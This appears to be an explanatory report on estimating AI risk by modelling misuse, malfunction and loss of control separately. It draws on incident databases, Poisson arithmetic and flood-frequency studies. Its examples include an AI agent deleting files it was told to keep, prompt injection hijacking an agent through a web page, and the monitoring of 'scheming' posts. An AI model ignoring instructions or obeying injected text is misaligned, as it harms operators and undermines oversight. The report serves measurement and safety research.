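# Modelling AI failure classes separately and combining them into one risk estimate

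## What does it mean to model AI failures separately before combining them?

Modelling AI failures separately means grouping harmful events involving AI by how they arise, estimating how often the events in each group happen and how much harm they do, and then combining the estimates into one risk figure. Nuclear engineers, flood hydrologists and insurers worked on the same problem long before anyone kept lists of AI incidents.

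Suppose a year's list of AI failures has three entries. A finance clerk wires money abroad after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a real person) of the clerk's director. A self-driving car hits a cyclist. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deletes files that its operator had told it to leave alone. A company board wants one number for the harm to expect next year. "Three incidents a year" is correct but nearly useless, because it leaves out how bad each event was and how many calls, miles and tasks the three events came from. It also gives no reason to think that the fraud helps predict car crashes.

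### Incidents, exposure, rates and severity

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known public collections. The editors of the AI Incident Database accept "near harm" events. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could have. If the operator restored the deleted files from a backup within the hour, the list has three incidents by the first definition and perhaps two by the second. A single entry can also cover many events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 12 entries, which represented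 somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances because a few entries described whole platforms.

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven, tasks run or system-years. A rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, and a count without exposure is not a rate. The same chatbot study supplies the arithmetic. Its unit of exposure is a conversation in which a US user seeks support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and its harmful event is such a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them:

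2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 0.60 per conversation
2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 0.33 per conversation

The estimated number of harms rose by two thirds, while harm per use fell by almost half. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the levels, because Mengesha and colleagues took the rates of bad answers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published for self-harm conversations it described as challenging, and applied them to all self-harm conversations on all chatbots. The direction is also uncertain. Allowing for errors of a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in exposure, they gave a weight of 58.6% to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

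Severity is the size of the harm done by one incident, in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths. With it the pieces fit together:

expected harm per year = exposure per year × rate × average severity

If a fleet drives 10 million miles a year, crashes 0.5 times per million miles and causes $40,000 of damage per crash, the expected harm is 5 crashes and $200,000. (These figures are invented, as are those for fleets and losses below.)

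Five crashes a year is an average, and the actual count varies from year to year. The usual starting model for this variation is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate. If the expected count is m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m) m^k / k!, and the variance of the count equals its mean. For m = 5, the standard deviation is about 2.2. Roughly three years in four would bring between three and seven crashes, and fewer than one in a hundred would bring none, so a rise from five crashes to seven is weak evidence that the cars have become worse. The independence assumption suits crashes better than fraud. One crash seldom makes the next more likely, but a fraud kit that works will sell to other fraudsters, and their attacks then arrive in clusters.

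### Pooling and combining

"Pooling" can mean two different things. Statisticians pool data when they fit one common value to several groups, while insurers pool risks when they put many policies into one portfolio and add up the losses. People arguing about whether to "pool" AI failures may not notice at first that they mean different things, so it helps to use a separate word for each.

*Pooling* means fitting one rate to data from several groups, on the assumption that they share it. If fleet A had 6 crashes in 10 million miles and fleet B had 2 in 10 million, the separate estimates are 0.6 and 0.2 crashes per million miles. The pooled estimate is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, which is wrong for both fleets unless they are equally safe.

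*Combining* means putting the results of separate class models together into one risk estimate. Suppose a crash model based on miles predicts $320,000 of damage next year, a fraud model based on the number of people fraudsters approach predicts $2 million, and an agent model based on tasks run predicts $100,000. The combined expectation is $2.42 million. The results can be added because they are all in dollars, so there is no need to convert miles, people approached and tasks into a common unit.

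An analyst can pool without combining, by pooling the two fleets and publishing a crash rate, or combine without pooling, by fitting each of the three classes to its own data and totalling the losses. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) did neither in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, their study of 75 self-driving incidents and 296 deepfake incidents. They measured exposure for the cars in autonomous miles reported to the California motor vehicle authority. No such record exists for deepfakes, so they used the stars that programmers give to software projects on GitHub, discounted with a half-life of 24 months, as a proxy for the tools in circulation. They gave no total for the two classes. Incidents per mile and incidents per star can't be added directly, so a total would require first converting each into expected harm per year.

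Pooling and combining also fail for different reasons. Pooling assumes that the groups share a rate, and data can provide evidence against that. Combining doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a common unit of harm and, for anything beyond the average, a view on whether bad years in one class tend to be bad years in another.

### How analysts draw the classes

A failure class is a group of incidents thought to arise in the same way. Existing schemes divide incidents by intent, mechanism or type of harm, and most were designed to organise policy or research rather than to model how often incidents occur.

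The simplest way to separate AI failures seems to be by intent, meaning whether someone meant to do harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is an MIT database whose March 2026 version held 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier documents. Its "causal taxonomy" classifies each risk by intent, by the entity whose decision or action caused it (human or AI), and by timing (before or after deployment), with an "other" option in each part for unclear cases. It defines a risk as intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the entity pursuing the goal may be an AI system. Entity and intent together therefore come close to yielding three familiar classes. Misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it, is human and intentional. Malfunction, in which a system fails at its intended function and no one intends the harm, is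 AI and unintentional. The third class is AI and intentional, and includes an agent that deletes files because deletion serves its goal.

An incident report rarely shows which of these happened. The agent may instead have lost track of the instruction halfway through a long task, which would make its case an ordinary malfunction with the same visible result. Even among the written risks that Slattery and colleagues could code, intent was unclear in about three in ten.

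Mechanism gives a finer division. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm
- AI misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions
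- attacks on AI systems

The unintentional failure classes are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage where it is deployed.

The deepfake fraud is misuse if the fraudster used a general-purpose video tool and harm by design if a developer built the tool for deception, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. The study lists crashes involving driver-assistance systems both as AI failures and as failures of oversight. Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. She classifies edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. This convention is reasonable for describing incidents but causes a problem in a rate model, because it moves every doubtful case from the misuse count to another class.

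The domain taxonomy, the second scheme from Slattery and colleagues, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Fraud has its own subdomain (4.3) under malicious actors. Domain 7, on system safety, includes both systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones (7.1) and systems that lack capability or robustness (7.3). An analyst will therefore put the disobedient agent and the crashed car in the same class when working with domains, but in separate classes when working with subdomains. The domains can also overlap.

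Dividing failures by type of harm helps with estimating severity but is poorly suited to estimating rates. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) found that the MIT domains sort types of risk and leave out some of the harms policymakers ask about, such as deaths or financial loss. Mylius therefore had a language model rate each incident's severity in ten harm categories, without treating the same level as equal across categories. Within each category, the incidents are at least roughly comparable, which helps with estimating severity. Rates are harder to estimate because incidents in the same category can have different causes and measures of exposure, as with a deepfake fraud and an accounting agent's mistaken payment, which are both financial losses.

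Failures can be classified on different bases for different purposes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents separately for harm, failure mode and harmed party, with as many failure modes per incident as applied. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified each of ten incidents under five taxonomies. Multiple labels are fine for describing incidents, but when class rates are added together, each incident has to belong to only one class so that the total doesn't count it twice.

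### Where loss of control belongs

Many discussions of AI risk divide it into misuse, malfunction and loss of control. In the broad sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts against or outside its operators' instructions. In severe cases, the operators cannot regain control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to reliability, but reserves the term for severe cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It treats present-day behaviour that goes against a user's or developer's intentions as a matter of reliability, so the agent that deleted the files would not count as loss of control. The report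 adds that a person might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, so its chapter on malfunctions includes an intentional cause.

Other schemes put loss of control elsewhere. Hoffmann has no such mechanism. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a spectrum from "deviation", which includes minor events, through "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but not impossible to contain, to a "strict" form that ends in human extinction. According to the playbook, either misalignment (a system whose goals conflict with its developers' or users' intentions) or a "pure malfunction" could cause the bounded and strict forms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) places loss of control under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", one of five areas. It defines this area largely by how widespread and irreversible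 the consequences are.

| Scheme | Deepfake fraud | Self-driving crash | Agent that ignored an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, six mechanisms | AI misuse or harm by design | AI failure, or oversight failure if a driver was supervising | No class of its own; AI failure is nearest |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Fraud and scams (4.3) | Lack of robustness (7.3) | Conflicting goals (7.1) or lack of robustness (7.3) |
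| Mylius, harm types | Financial loss | Physical harm, property damage | Depends on what the files were worth |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability), if the car falls within their scope of general-purpose AI | Malfunction (reliability) |

The disagreement arises because "misuse" describes what a person wanted, "malfunction" describes how a system performed, and "loss of control" describes who is directing the system. One event can fit all three descriptions, so the classes overlap until someone adds a rule of precedence. One workable rule is to classify an event as misuse if a person intended the harm, as loss of control if nobody did but the system acted against or outside its operators' instructions, and as malfunction otherwise. The three entries on the board's list then fall into three different classes. The order of these tests is a choice, and it can change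 the result. If an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the event is misuse under this rule, but it would be loss of control if that test came first.

### Three decisions

The board's analyst has to decide which classes to separate, how to model each one, and how to combine the results.

Modelling failure classes separately is worthwhile when they differ in what drives them or in what counts as exposure. Crashes accumulate with miles driven, whereas fraud depends on people who choose targets and change methods. Mengesha and colleagues observe that these people do not declare their activity, and their failed attempts go unreported. Deepfake scams and cyberattacks were both "unclassifiable" in their analysis, so a well-defined class can still lack a usable denominator. Each further split also leaves fewer incidents per class, which is a problem when the list has only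 three entries.

Each failure class can use a different kind of model. A Poisson rate per mile may be enough for the cars, while the fraud model has to allow for clusters, and severe loss of control has no series of past events from which to calculate a rate. When groups within a class are similar but not identical, the analyst can use partial pooling, which estimates a separate rate for each group but moves it toward the average across groups by an amount that depends on the data.

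The analyst combines the classes last but should choose the unit for the total at the start. If the board wants dollars, someone has to put a price on the cyclist's injuries, and if it wants deaths, the fraud adds almost nothing to the total. The analyst also has to ask whether losses in the different classes tend to rise together. For example, the release of a more capable model could help fraudsters and increase the number of agents in use in the same year. The expected total would still be the sum of the three expected losses, but a very bad year would be more likely than if the three classes were independent.

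## What goes wrong when one rate is fitted to mixed failures?

The simplest option for the board's analyst is to count incidents of every class on one list and fit one rate to the total. This sometimes works as well as separating the classes, depending on what the board wants to know and whether the mix (the shares of misuse, malfunction and loss of control among the incidents) stays the same.

### When one rate is enough

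Suppose misuse incidents and malfunctions follow independent Poisson processes with expected counts of λ₁ and λ₂ a year. A total of n can consist of k misuse incidents and n − k malfunctions, for any k from 0 to n, so its probability is a sum over k:

P(n) = Σ [e^(−λ₁) λ₁^k / k!] × [e^(−λ₂) λ₂^(n−k) / (n−k)!]

Taking out the common factor e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)) / n! leaves the sum of n! / (k!(n−k)!) × λ₁^k λ₂^(n−k), which equals (λ₁+λ₂)^n by the binomial theorem. Therefore

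P(n) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)) (λ₁+λ₂)^n / n!

This is again a Poisson distribution, and its rate is the sum of the two rates. Adding a third class works the same way.

Sorting the incidents by class doesn't make the estimate of the total more precise. Suppose a year has 200 misuse incidents, 95 malfunctions and 5 cases of loss of control. Those counts are the three separate estimates, and since a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, they are also the estimated variances. Adding them gives a total of 300 with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17. An analyst who ignored the labels would get the same estimate and the same standard deviation.

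The classes don't even need to have the same rate. The two fleets in the earlier example crashed 0.6 and 0.2 times per million miles, and the pooled rate of 0.4 was wrong for both of them. But if each fleet drives 10 million miles again, the pooled rate predicts 8 crashes in total, and so do the separate rates. The pooled rate R is an average of the class rates r, weighted by each class's share w of the exposure:

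R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The pooled rate gives the right total as long as each fleet's share of the miles stays the same. If fleet B expands to 30 million miles while fleet A stays at 10 million, the pooled rate predicts 16 crashes and the separate rates predict 12. The same is true of average severity, so expected harm is also right when the mix is fixed.

A pooled Poisson model understates the chance of a very bad year if bad years for different failure classes tend to coincide. Separate Poisson models do too if the analyst combines them as if they were independent, so this is not a reason to model the classes separately.

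### Three classes that grow at different speeds

A single fitted rate becomes unreliable when the mix of failures changes. The numbers below are invented. For every class, "severe" means that the harm exceeds a threshold the board has chosen. Loss of control has its broad meaning here, so most cases of it are minor.

| Class | Incidents this year | Yearly growth factor | Chance that an incident is severe | Expected severe incidents this year | Incidents after three years | Expected severe incidents after three years |
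|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 200 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 675 | 0.68 |
| Malfunction | 95 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 126 | 0.25 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 135 | 6.75 |
| Total | 300 | | | 0.64 | 936 | 7.7 |

An analyst with a single list sees only the totals. If each class also grew by its factor in the table last year, the total rose from about 221.4 to 300, a growth factor of 1.355. Three more years at that rate give about 747 incidents. The average chance that an incident is severe is 0.64 ÷ 300, or about 0.0021, which gives 1.6 severe incidents. If the growth factors in the table hold, the pooled forecast is a fifth too low for all incidents, and there will be almost five times as many severe incidents as it predicts.

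Most of the second error arises because the pooled model applies today's average severity to a different mix of incidents. Loss of control makes up 1.7% of incidents now and 14% after three years. Even with the correct total of 936 incidents, the pooled model would predict only 2.0 severe ones.

The pooled model always underpredicts future incident counts if the classes have different, constant growth factors. Overall growth in any year is the average of the class factors, weighted by current shares, and the shares keep shifting toward the fastest-growing class. In this example, the overall growth factor rises from 1.355 to 1.40, 1.45 and then 1.54, although no class is speeding up. An analyst who refits the pooled model every year will therefore underpredict the count, but only slightly. For next year, the pooled model predicts 407 incidents and the separate models predict 420. The pooled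 forecast of severe incidents, however, is already nearly a third too low (0.87 against 1.26).

Almost the whole gap in severe incidents comes from the assumption that loss-of-control incidents will triple every year for three years. With a 5% chance that each one is severe, they account for 6.75 of the 7.7 severe incidents the separate models predict. If growth slows to a factor of 2 in the second year and 1.5 in the third, there will be 45 loss-of-control incidents instead of 135, and the separate models predict 3.2 severe incidents in total. If loss of control grows only as fast as misuse from now on, the separate models predict 1.8, close to the pooled model's 1.6.

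The evidence for tripling would also be very weak. Tripling to five incidents implies 1.7 last year, but a real count is a whole number. With two incidents last year, the growth factor is 2.5 and the separate models predict 4.8 severe incidents after three years. With one, the factor is 5 and they predict 32. If both years' counts are treated as Poisson, the 95% confidence interval for the growth factor from two incidents to five runs from about 0.4 to 26, so the class might be shrinking. The 5% chance of severity couldn't be estimated from this record either, since five incidents with that chance would most likely include no severe ones.

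So the separate forecast of 7.7 is not much more trustworthy than the pooled 1.6, but with it the board can see which number to argue about. Nobody would guess from the overall growth factor of 1.355 that the forecast depends on five incidents out of 300.

### Safeguards that work on one class

A pooled model can also lead a company to buy the wrong safeguard. Suppose it can afford either identity checks that would halve misuse or tighter agent permissions that would halve loss of control. With this year's numbers, the identity checks prevent 100 incidents, a third of the total, but reduce expected severe incidents only from 0.64 to 0.54 (16%). The tighter permissions prevent 2.5 incidents, less than 1% of the total, but reduce expected severe incidents by 20%.

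With one average severity for all incidents, severe incidents must fall in proportion to the total. The pooled model therefore shows a reduction of a third from the identity checks and less than 1% from the permissions, which ranks them in the wrong order. Waiting for results wouldn't correct the mistake, because the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 17. A drop of 2.5 incidents would be too small to detect, even if the permissions worked exactly as planned.

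### When the overall trend reverses

A change in mix can even make the overall rate rise while the rate of every class falls, or the reverse. In this invented example, a company's system answers questions in a chat window and also carries out longer tasks as an agent. Exposure is the number of tasks of either kind, and the rates are per million tasks.

| Kind of use | Tasks, year 1 | Incidents, year 1 | Rate, year 1 | Tasks, year 2 | Incidents, year 2 | Rate, year 2 |
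|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9 million | 90 | 10 | 6 million | 48 | 8 |
| Agent | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 4 million | 320 | 80 |
| All | 10 million | 190 | 19 | 10 million | 368 | 36.8 |

Both kinds of use became safer by a fifth, but the overall rate nearly doubled. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The change in the overall rate has two parts, one from the changes within each kind of use (at the new weights) and one from the change in the weights (at the old rates):

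within: 0.6 × (8 − 10) + 0.4 × (80 − 100) = −9.2
mix: (0.6 − 0.9) × 10 + (0.4 − 0.1) × 100 = +27

Together they give the observed rise of 17.8. The overall rate of 36.8 is correct, since the company did cause almost twice as many incidents with the same number of tasks. An insurer setting next year's premium should care about that rate, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that last year's fixes had failed.

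The opposite case seems more dangerous for oversight that relies on headline rates. If the two years in the table were reversed, both kinds of use would become 25% more dangerous while the overall rate fell by almost half. A regulator who followed only the overall rate would think safety had improved. There is a related doubt about the estimated fall in chatbot harms from 0.60 to 0.33 per self-harm conversation. Mengesha and colleagues applied one company's rates to every chatbot, so users moving to safer or more dangerous chatbots would not have changed their figures.

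### Rivers that flood for several reasons

These examples are arithmetic, so they don't show how large the errors are in practice. Flood hydrology has real records that can be used to check. Hydrologists usually take the largest flow of each year at a river gauge, fit a curve to these annual peaks and use it to estimate the size of rare floods. The 100-year flood, for example, is the flow that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The standard curve in the United States is the log-Pearson Type III distribution, which has three parameters.

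One gauge may record floods caused by snowmelt, ordinary rainstorms and hurricanes. Most annual peaks can come from a common and fairly harmless cause, and these peaks largely determine the shape of the curve, while the flood that could destroy a dam comes from a rarer cause. This is the severity problem from the example above. Flood analysis is little help with the growth problem, because the standard method assumes that the processes behind floods don't change over time.

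*Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compares the standard flood curve with a mixture of two curves for Pueblo Dam in Colorado. Snowmelt causes most of the annual peaks there, usually below 283 cubic metres per second, and summer rainstorms cause most of the larger ones. The study used 81 years of annual peaks, three earlier historical floods and geological evidence of one older flood. The choice of model made almost no difference to the estimate of the 100-year flood. But a flood expected once in 1,000 years under the standard curve was expected roughly once in 525 years under the mixture.

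Federal rules allow one expected death per 1,000 years, and a failure of the dam would kill an estimated 131 to 376 people, so a flood should flow over the top less often than once in 131,000 to 376,000 years. The standard curve gave one such flood every 119,000 to 663,000 years, depending on the assumed shape of the flood wave, so the dam might or might not meet the rules. The mixture gave one every 25,000 to 44,000 years, so the dam would not meet them in any case.

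This case does not show that the dam is unsafe. Roop-Eckart and colleagues call their assessment illustrative and unsuitable for real decisions, and an earlier study that simulated extreme rainfall over the river basin found that the dam met the standard. The flood record goes back less than a thousand years, so nobody can check a 25,000-year estimate against it. The individual floods were also unlabelled, so the mixture's two groups were inferred from the sizes of the peaks alone, using seven parameters. The case does show that two models can agree within the range of the data and still differ by a factor of about ten on the event that matters.

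### What the federal guidelines advise

The U.S. Water Resources Council's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency Bulletin 17* (1976) addresses this problem in flood records, and its successor, Bulletin 17B (1982), repeats the advice almost word for word. If a river's floods have clearly different and mostly unrelated causes, the analyst may get a more reliable result by sorting the floods by cause, fitting a curve to each group and combining the curves. An unusually skewed curve, or one with a sudden change of slope, is a typical sign of mixed causes. Sorting by calendar date is acceptable only if the seasons clearly have different kinds of floods, as in California's Sierra Nevada, where rain floods come mainly from November to March and snowmelt floods from April to July. If there is no objective and hydrologically meaningful way to separate the groups, the analyst has to treat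 the record as one population.

The current version, Bulletin 17C (*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), keeps these rules. It adds that there may not be enough data for separate curves, or that the results may be less reliable. The advice reflects long professional experience, but England and colleagues say they did not evaluate the procedures for separating and combining floods, and they list the subject for future work.

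The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group, a federal group, was more sceptical about separating floods by cause. According to its *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), the standard curve often approximates a mixture well, and then the extra calculation has no benefit. Different causes alone do not justify separating the floods. There must also be a visible misfit, such as a kink in the data, or an important source of floods must be missing from the record.

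The second condition is easy to overlook because a short record without any hurricanes may fit a single curve perfectly and still contain no information about hurricane floods. The work group recommends looking at longer records from nearby rivers, then using historical storms or rainfall models to estimate hurricane floods separately. An AI incident list with no severe loss of control has the same gap, however well a curve fits the listed incidents.

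### Studies of separated floods

The US Geological Survey studied this problem in Massachusetts, where rivers have ordinary floods, floods from tropical cyclones and floods released by breaking ice jams. In *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis*, Murphy (2001) fitted one curve to the whole record and a separate curve to each group, then measured how closely each followed the data on a probability plot. The single curve fitted poorly. A few very large floods gave it a strong skew, and it underestimated tropical cyclone floods at gauges with little data.

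Murphy also developed an equation for estimating mixed floods on rivers without a gauge, but it was so complex that it needed its own computer program, a practical drawback that a comparison of fits doesn't show. The equation did not fit into the existing USGS software, so in its guidance for *Massachusetts* the agency told users to keep using equations from 1983 until someone wrote the program.

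In *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses*, Breverman, Bartles and colleagues sorted floods on Pennsylvania's Lehigh River by cause, using a simple automatic rule. They attributed a flood to a tropical cyclone if the cyclone's track had passed within 250 kilometres of the gauge in the days before. If not, they checked for a substantial loss of snow, and they classified everything else as rainfall. Written storm reports confirmed all the cyclone floods. Across five gauge records, estimates of the 50- to 100-year flood from separate curves for each cause differed from single-curve estimates by 9% to 85%, and were usually larger.

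Not all of this difference comes from the separation. The single curve used one peak per year plus historical information, such as the fact that the flood of August 1955 was the largest at the town of Bethlehem since at least 1786. The separate curves for rain and snow used every flood above a threshold, and the separated method left out the historical information. Cyclones determine the rare end of the combined curve, but all gauges except one had fewer than ten cyclone floods. Breverman and colleagues point out that the 1955 flood may remain the largest for another 200 years, in which case it would be rarer than their method implies. Because the 85% difference depends on so few storms, I would treat it as a reason to look for more evidence about cyclones rather than as a measurement of the single curve's error.

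Simulations avoid this difficulty because the true answer is known. Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, simulated rivers with five types of flood and estimated their 100-year floods first with one curve for the annual peaks, then with a separate curve for each type. The table gives the average error for 30-year records as a share of the true value. Positive numbers are underestimates, and heavy-tailed types produce extreme floods more often.

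| Simulated river | One curve | Separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| One flood of each type per year, all types alike | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| One flood of each type per year, two types heavy-tailed | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Two floods of each type per year, all types alike | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Two floods of each type per year, two types heavy-tailed | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The separate curves do better in three of the four cases, but mixing is not the main reason. With two floods of each type per year, the single curve's estimate is 40% too low even when all five types are identical. Making two of the types heavy-tailed adds only 10 percentage points to that error, or about 21 with 100-year records. Fischer attributes the underestimate to keeping only one flood per year, which discards many large ones. The simulation also favours the separate curves somewhat, because it generates floods from the same kind of model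 they use and gives them the true chance of crossing each threshold. Fischer still recommends the single curve for rivers whose flood types are similar and occur about once a year each.

### Where a single curve was adequate

Barth, Villarini and White (2019) provide the best count of how often separating flood types changes the estimate on real rivers. In *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis*, they examined 43 gauges in the western United States and separated floods caused by atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air from the ocean) from all other floods. The single curve fitted to all floods was similar to the curve combining the two groups at 34 gauges. At the other nine, the curves differed notably for the largest floods, which are the ones engineers design for.

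Separating the floods also tended to widen the confidence intervals for very small and very large floods, mainly because each group had fewer floods than the whole record. This happened even with good records, which had at least 50 annual peaks per gauge and at least 25 from atmospheric rivers. The loss of precision would be far greater with the five loss-of-control incidents in the example above.

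Two studies by the US Army Corps of Engineers show why it is hard to know in advance whether a river needs separate curves for different kinds of flood. Christensen and Hayes, in *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, describe the Elkhorn River in Nebraska, where separate curves seemed unnecessary until March 2019, when heavy rain fell on a record snowpack. After that flood, a single curve no longer gave a realistic fit at the gauge they show. The engineers separated snowmelt floods from rain floods, but examining every flood at 14 gauges would have cost too much, so they classified floods from January to March as snowmelt and the rest as rain. They checked 14 floods from February and March at one gauge and kept the rule even though two had been caused by rain alone.

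At Glendive, Montana, engineers expected to need separate curves because ice jams on the Yellowstone River had repeatedly threatened the town. But combining the separate curves gave nearly the same result as fitting a single curve. Almost all yearly peak flows occur between May and July, when the river is free of ice, and flows during ice jams are relatively small. Because a jam blocks the channel, however, even a small flow can push the water very high, and a jam in March 2014 forced people to evacuate. A single curve was adequate for the river's flow, but the engineers had to analyse water levels separately to assess the danger from ice.

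## What can existing AI incident records say about each class?

No system records every AI incident, so an analyst who wants to model misuse, malfunction and loss of control separately has to work from lists that other people compiled from news stories and social media posts. These lists contain hundreds of cases of misuse and of malfunction, and one monitoring project has collected well over a thousand cases that it calls loss of control, but almost none of the cases come with a measure of exposure.

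### Lists built from the news

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles they have read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Human editors group the submissions into incidents, of which there were 1,460 at that time. Misuse here covers much more than chatbots and deepfakes. Incident 1697 on the front page of the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. (The number is an identifier, not a running total.)

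The OECD's monitor draws its records from news articles rather than from contributors. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles, each about a single event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

That is more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database has, but part of the difference is double counting. The monitor processes articles in a four-day window, so it can record a follow-up story a month later as a new incident. It also counts some general articles about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for their study of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend pieces. Self-harm cases lead to lawsuits and months of coverage, so the overcount is probably smaller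 for most other topics.

The third news-based source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, adds no incidents of its own. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker can't serve as an independent check on the database's totals. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the counts from its export of 10 June 2026:

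| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |
| Total | 1,498 | 100% |

The malicious-actors domain is close to misuse. The system-safety domain combines malfunction with loss of control, and the domain counts don't separate them.

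The other five domains hold 617 incidents, 41% of the total, and mostly describe the kind of harm. If all 617 were malfunctions, adding the 314 system-safety incidents would make 931 non-misuse incidents, against 567 for misuse. If all 617 were misuse, there would be 1,184 misuse incidents against 314. The export therefore doesn't show whether misuse or non-misuse incidents are more common on the list.

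### What reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances multiply, so if events passed each filter 70% of the time (an invented figure), about 12% of incidents would appear in the database.

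Some incidents pass these filters far more easily than others. A fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly appear in the records. But in a country where few people speak English, a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may do harm for years without anyone describing the pattern. So the ratio of misuse to malfunction on a news-based list is a poor estimate of the true ratio.

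Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where the gap can be measured, because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting the database counts by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

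The two records can move in opposite directions. After Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the news-based series rose because the suspension attracted heavy coverage. An analyst who fitted a malfunction model to that series would have wrongly concluded that the suspension made the cars more dangerous.

Reporting delays also differ by class. Since 2021, the median delay between a deepfake incident and a report of it has been one day. For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay distribution with a median of about 17 days, but the average delay was 170 days because some reports came very late. The list therefore undercounts incidents in the most recent months, more so for self-driving cars than for deepfakes.

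Most misuse has no mandatory record to compare with news reports. Mengesha and colleagues looked for AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms and found one match in the AI Incident Database for the year to October 2024 and two for the year after. Over the same two periods, the telecoms company Verizon, which compiles breach investigations from many contributors, recorded 927 and then 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance firms of all sizes. No source records how many of these breaches involved attackers using AI, so the number could be anywhere from a handful to hundreds.

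### The Loss of Control Observatory

An AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files seldom makes the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, therefore used funding from the UK's AI Security Institute to build a monitor that looks for such cases in posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

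Keyword searches found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside suspicious behaviour or an alarmed reaction and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, passed 183,420 of them. These are the "183,000 transcripts" in the study's headline result, and most show nothing of interest. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

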